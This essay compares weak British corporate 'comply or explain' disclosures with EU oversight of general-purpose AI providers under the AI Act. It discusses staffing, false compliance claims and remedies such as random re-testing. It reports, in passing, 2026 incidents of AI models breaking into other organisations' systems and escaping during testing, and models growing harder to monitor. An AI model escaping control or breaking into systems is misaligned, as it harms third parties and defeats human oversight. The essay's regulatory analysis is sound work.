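Many British companies explain their departures badly. This is a warning for the EU only if whatever causes it is also present in AI regulation.

### The British record

Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Corporate Governance in the UK*, examined 245 non-financial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large companies listed in London, between 1998 and 2004. They checked whether each company followed eight provisions of the code then in force and, if not, what it wrote about this in its annual report.

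The share of the companies that followed all eight provisions rose from less than 10% in 1998 to 56% in 2004, but their explanations for departures were often poor. They gave no reason for 17% of departures, although the code required one. About six in ten departures had an unconvincing explanation, and about two in ten had a genuine one.

The researchers counted an explanation as specific if it gave facts about the company's own circumstances that someone could check. BBA passed this test in 1998 by explaining that it had not appointed a senior independent director because three new non-executives had joined within the past year and it wanted to give the board time to settle. Reuters failed a year later by calling such an appointment "unnecessary at present". The test is generous, since a company could pass it with a specific but bad reason.

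Most companies repeated the same explanation every year until they switched to full compliance, and those with poor explanations switched sooner. If investors had been asking for better explanations, some companies would presumably have improved theirs first. Arcot and colleagues conclude that any pressure from shareholders was to comply.

Investors might have earned more by reading companies' explanations more closely. The researchers put companies that complied, or that departed with a specific explanation, into one hypothetical portfolio, and companies that departed with a vague explanation or none into another. The first portfolio returned 5% more a year. When two of the researchers compared companies with similar sizes and ratios of book value to market value, the gap grew to more than 12%.

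The gap is suspiciously large. The calculation did not adjust for momentum (the tendency of shares that have recently risen to keep rising), which the researchers thought was likely to matter. They also chose companies that were in the index at the end of 2003, so they missed any that had collapsed or shrunk before then. Even if the gap is real, good explanations may not have caused it, because competent managers may both run their companies well and write better reports.

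The supermarket chain Morrison is the researchers' main example of how shareholders behaved. It departed from six of the eight provisions and gave poor reasons or none. In 2004 it reported that it had no audit committee and no non-executive directors, and added that its directors were "mindful" of the code. Shareholders apparently did not object while the company was doing well. Then it took over its rival Safeway and, in July 2004, issued its first profit warning. Three more soon followed, and over the next year its shares did nearly 40% worse than the FTSE 100 index. Under pressure from shareholders, Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

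According to the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), the number of companies disclosing a departure fell from 73 in the 2022 review to 25 in the 2025 review, out of a sample of 100. Some of this fall was probably a real change in behaviour. Many companies used to depart from a provision that aligns executives' pension contributions with those of the workforce, but only three did so in the 2025 sample.

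The FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026) reports that the number then rose to 39 in November 2026, in the first review under the 2024 Code. Perhaps companies now feel freer to depart from the Code, as the FRC would like, but the sample changes each year, so part of the rise could be chance. The FRC praised some of the explanations but called the overall quality inconsistent and in need of improvement, which is a modest result after more than thirty years.

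Academics disagree about how to fix this. Marc Moore, in *Whispering Sweet Nothings* (2009), blamed the lack of any formal check on what companies write. Keay also wants more regulatory oversight. Brian Cheffins and Bobby Reddy, in *Thirty Years and Done* (2022), proposed abolishing the UK Code.

The EU has more or less adopted Keay's solution by sending the explanations to a regulator. Abolishing the GPAI Code would have a very different effect from abolishing the British one, because the AI Act's duties would remain and providers would have to interpret them on their own.

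### Stock explanations

The FRC (2026) blames stock explanations on a culture in which companies, investors and their advisers regard departures with suspicion. Companies therefore declare full compliance even when another arrangement would suit them better, and their reports contain little about how they are run. Companies have little reason to write careful explanations if readers count departures and skip the reasons.

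The AI Office does read the reasons companies give. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about it. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked both companies for further details in November. A British board that publishes a vague explanation about its chair rarely faces such follow-up requests.

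Providers may still write vaguely at first and wait to see whether anyone complains. The AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training content, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many had supplied only sketchy information or none by August 2026. That month the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted those that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions, so it might not have contacted a company that published a vague summary and replied.

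The British habit of rewarding compliance could reappear in the EU. Providers that have not signed the GPAI Code can expect more questions, so a company might sign to avoid them even if one of the measures suits it badly. The strength of this incentive depends largely on whether a good gap analysis also reduces the number of questions. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the first requests did not go to every provider because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them. This suggests that being open with the AI Office can also spare a company some questions, whether or not it has signed.

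### False claims of full compliance

Some British companies do not explain their departures because they do not admit to them. The Financial Reporting Council found several that claimed full compliance but had clearly departed from at least one provision. It points out that a reader who discovers this will wonder what else in the annual report is wrong.

A signatory to the GPAI Code could also skip a measure without saying so, and this would be harder to catch. Anyone can compare the year a chair joined the board with the nine-year limit, but to find out whether a provider tested its model properly, an official has to know what a proper test looks like and then obtain the records. Signatories have a similar incentive to keep quiet, because admitting to a skipped measure invites questions and silence causes no trouble unless somebody notices. The main deterrent is that the Commission can fine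 a provider for a misleading answer to a formal request, but it has to know enough to ask about the skipped measure.

The campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. In Uuk's summary, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check these claims, including those about test results and the computing power used in training. A provider that understated its computing power might avoid the rules for systemic-risk models altogether.

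A provider may also break a commitment without knowing it. For example, it might promise to test its models in a secure environment and believe it is doing so until a model escapes. An honest mistake like this is more forgivable than a deliberate false claim, but the AI Office cannot detect either from the provider's own account.

### Too little monitoring

An investor who owns 1% of a company bears the full cost of any monitoring they do but receives roughly 1% of the benefit. Each investor therefore has a reason to leave the work to other shareholders, who may do the same. The AI Office has no one else to rely on, because its job is to supervise the providers of general-purpose AI models.

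The AI Office may still not have enough people. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If the safety chapter covers 5 to 15 providers, as its drafters expected, the 36-person evaluation unit that Stan described has two to seven people per provider.

That is probably enough to read every Model Report carefully, and it is more attention than most British companies get from any one shareholder. But it is not enough to repeat most of the tests, especially when each provider may release several models a year. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

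The AI Office can get some outside help. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, as Mätzler reports, and it can consult a panel of independent scientists. Most of the panel's members work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*, so they presumably have limited time for panel work. They can tell officials which questions to ask, but someone still has to review the answers.

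Shareholders' main reason for not monitoring therefore does not apply to the AI Office, but the office could still fail to monitor because it is overworked. If it has to choose which documents to examine closely, it will probably start with companies that have just had an incident, and a provider with no known problems could submit stock explanations for years.

### Acting too late

Morrison's shareholders did not insist on independent directors until the company was in trouble. Has the AI Office done any better?

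The Commission sent its first requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how providers protect their models from theft by humans or AI, how much access they give external evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. These questions are sensible to ask before anything goes wrong, but the requests came only weeks after several well-publicised security incidents, so it is hard to know whether the Commission would have asked them otherwise.

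The next steps were more clearly a reaction. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control. By November, according to Uuk, the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question is more encouraging because the danger may not have hurt anyone yet.

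All the steps reported by late November were requests for information. The open letter calls on the Commission to also use its other powers, which include evaluating models, imposing fines and removing models from the market. Four months is a short time to judge a regulator, and the Commission could not compel answers before August, whereas Morrison's shareholders could have acted years earlier.

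A dispute over the AI Act's scope may matter more than the Commission's speed. The incidents happened while the companies were testing their models, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Constantin reports that some lawyers think it does not, because the Act exempts research. If they are right, the AI Office might have to wait until a model is released before it could act, even with more staff. The GPAI Code does call for signatories to test during development, but a voluntary code presumably cannot extend the Commission's powers.

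Waiting is also more dangerous with AI. Morrison's shareholders lost money, but they could still appoint better directors. If criminals steal a copy of a powerful model, nobody can take it back.

### Possible remedies

The simplest remedy is to prescribe what an explanation must contain. In Britain, the FRC has published such criteria, but the quality of explanations remains uneven. Unlike the FRC, which can only encourage companies to write better explanations, the AI Office can keep asking until it gets an adequate one. It could start with the test that Arcot and colleagues used, and ask for facts about the provider's own situation that officials can check.

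The FRC's advice on board reviews would be easy to adapt. Under the UK Code, someone from outside the company should help review the board's performance at least every three years. In the FRC's example of a weak explanation, a company used an anonymous questionnaire instead and considered this sufficient. The FRC would have liked to know the date of the last outside review, the reason for not having one this time, what the internal review found, and whether the company planned to use an outsider again. An AI provider that relies on its own staff to test a model could answer almost the same questions, though providers might learn to answer only those questions and volunteer nothing else.

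Published summaries would let academics, journalists and rival companies look for mistakes the AI Office missed. Publication is not enough by itself, since British companies have published their explanations for decades without much improvement. But frontier AI has a more curious audience. The training summaries are a small example of how this can help, because anyone can see which ones are missing. Lawyers would probably make a public text vaguer than a confidential one, so a summary should supplement the full report, not replace it.

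Neither remedy would do much about a provider that misreports its tests, so somebody else has to check the results. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office has already held on how qualified and independent external evaluators should be. The AI Office also sought advice on "embedded" evaluations in the Commission's *Call for participants*, which presumably means that evaluators work inside the provider. Outside evaluators are only useful if they get enough access, so it is a good sign that the Commission asked about this in August.

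The AI Office would not have to repeat every test itself. If it gave each test an independent 10% chance of being repeated, and a provider had misreported five, it would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of repeating at least one of the five. A provider that did not know which tests the office would repeat might well decide that misreporting was not worth the risk, particularly if one discovery led to a full investigation.

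Finally, the EU could make some measures compulsory for all providers. Arcot and colleagues suggested this for the British rules on the number and independence of non-executive directors, because at least 95% of companies already followed them and the rest seldom had a good reason not to. In AI, external evaluation is an obvious candidate. The GPAI Code allows signatories only two exceptions to it, but a provider can avoid it by not signing. Making it compulsory for non-signatories would probably require a change to the AI Act.
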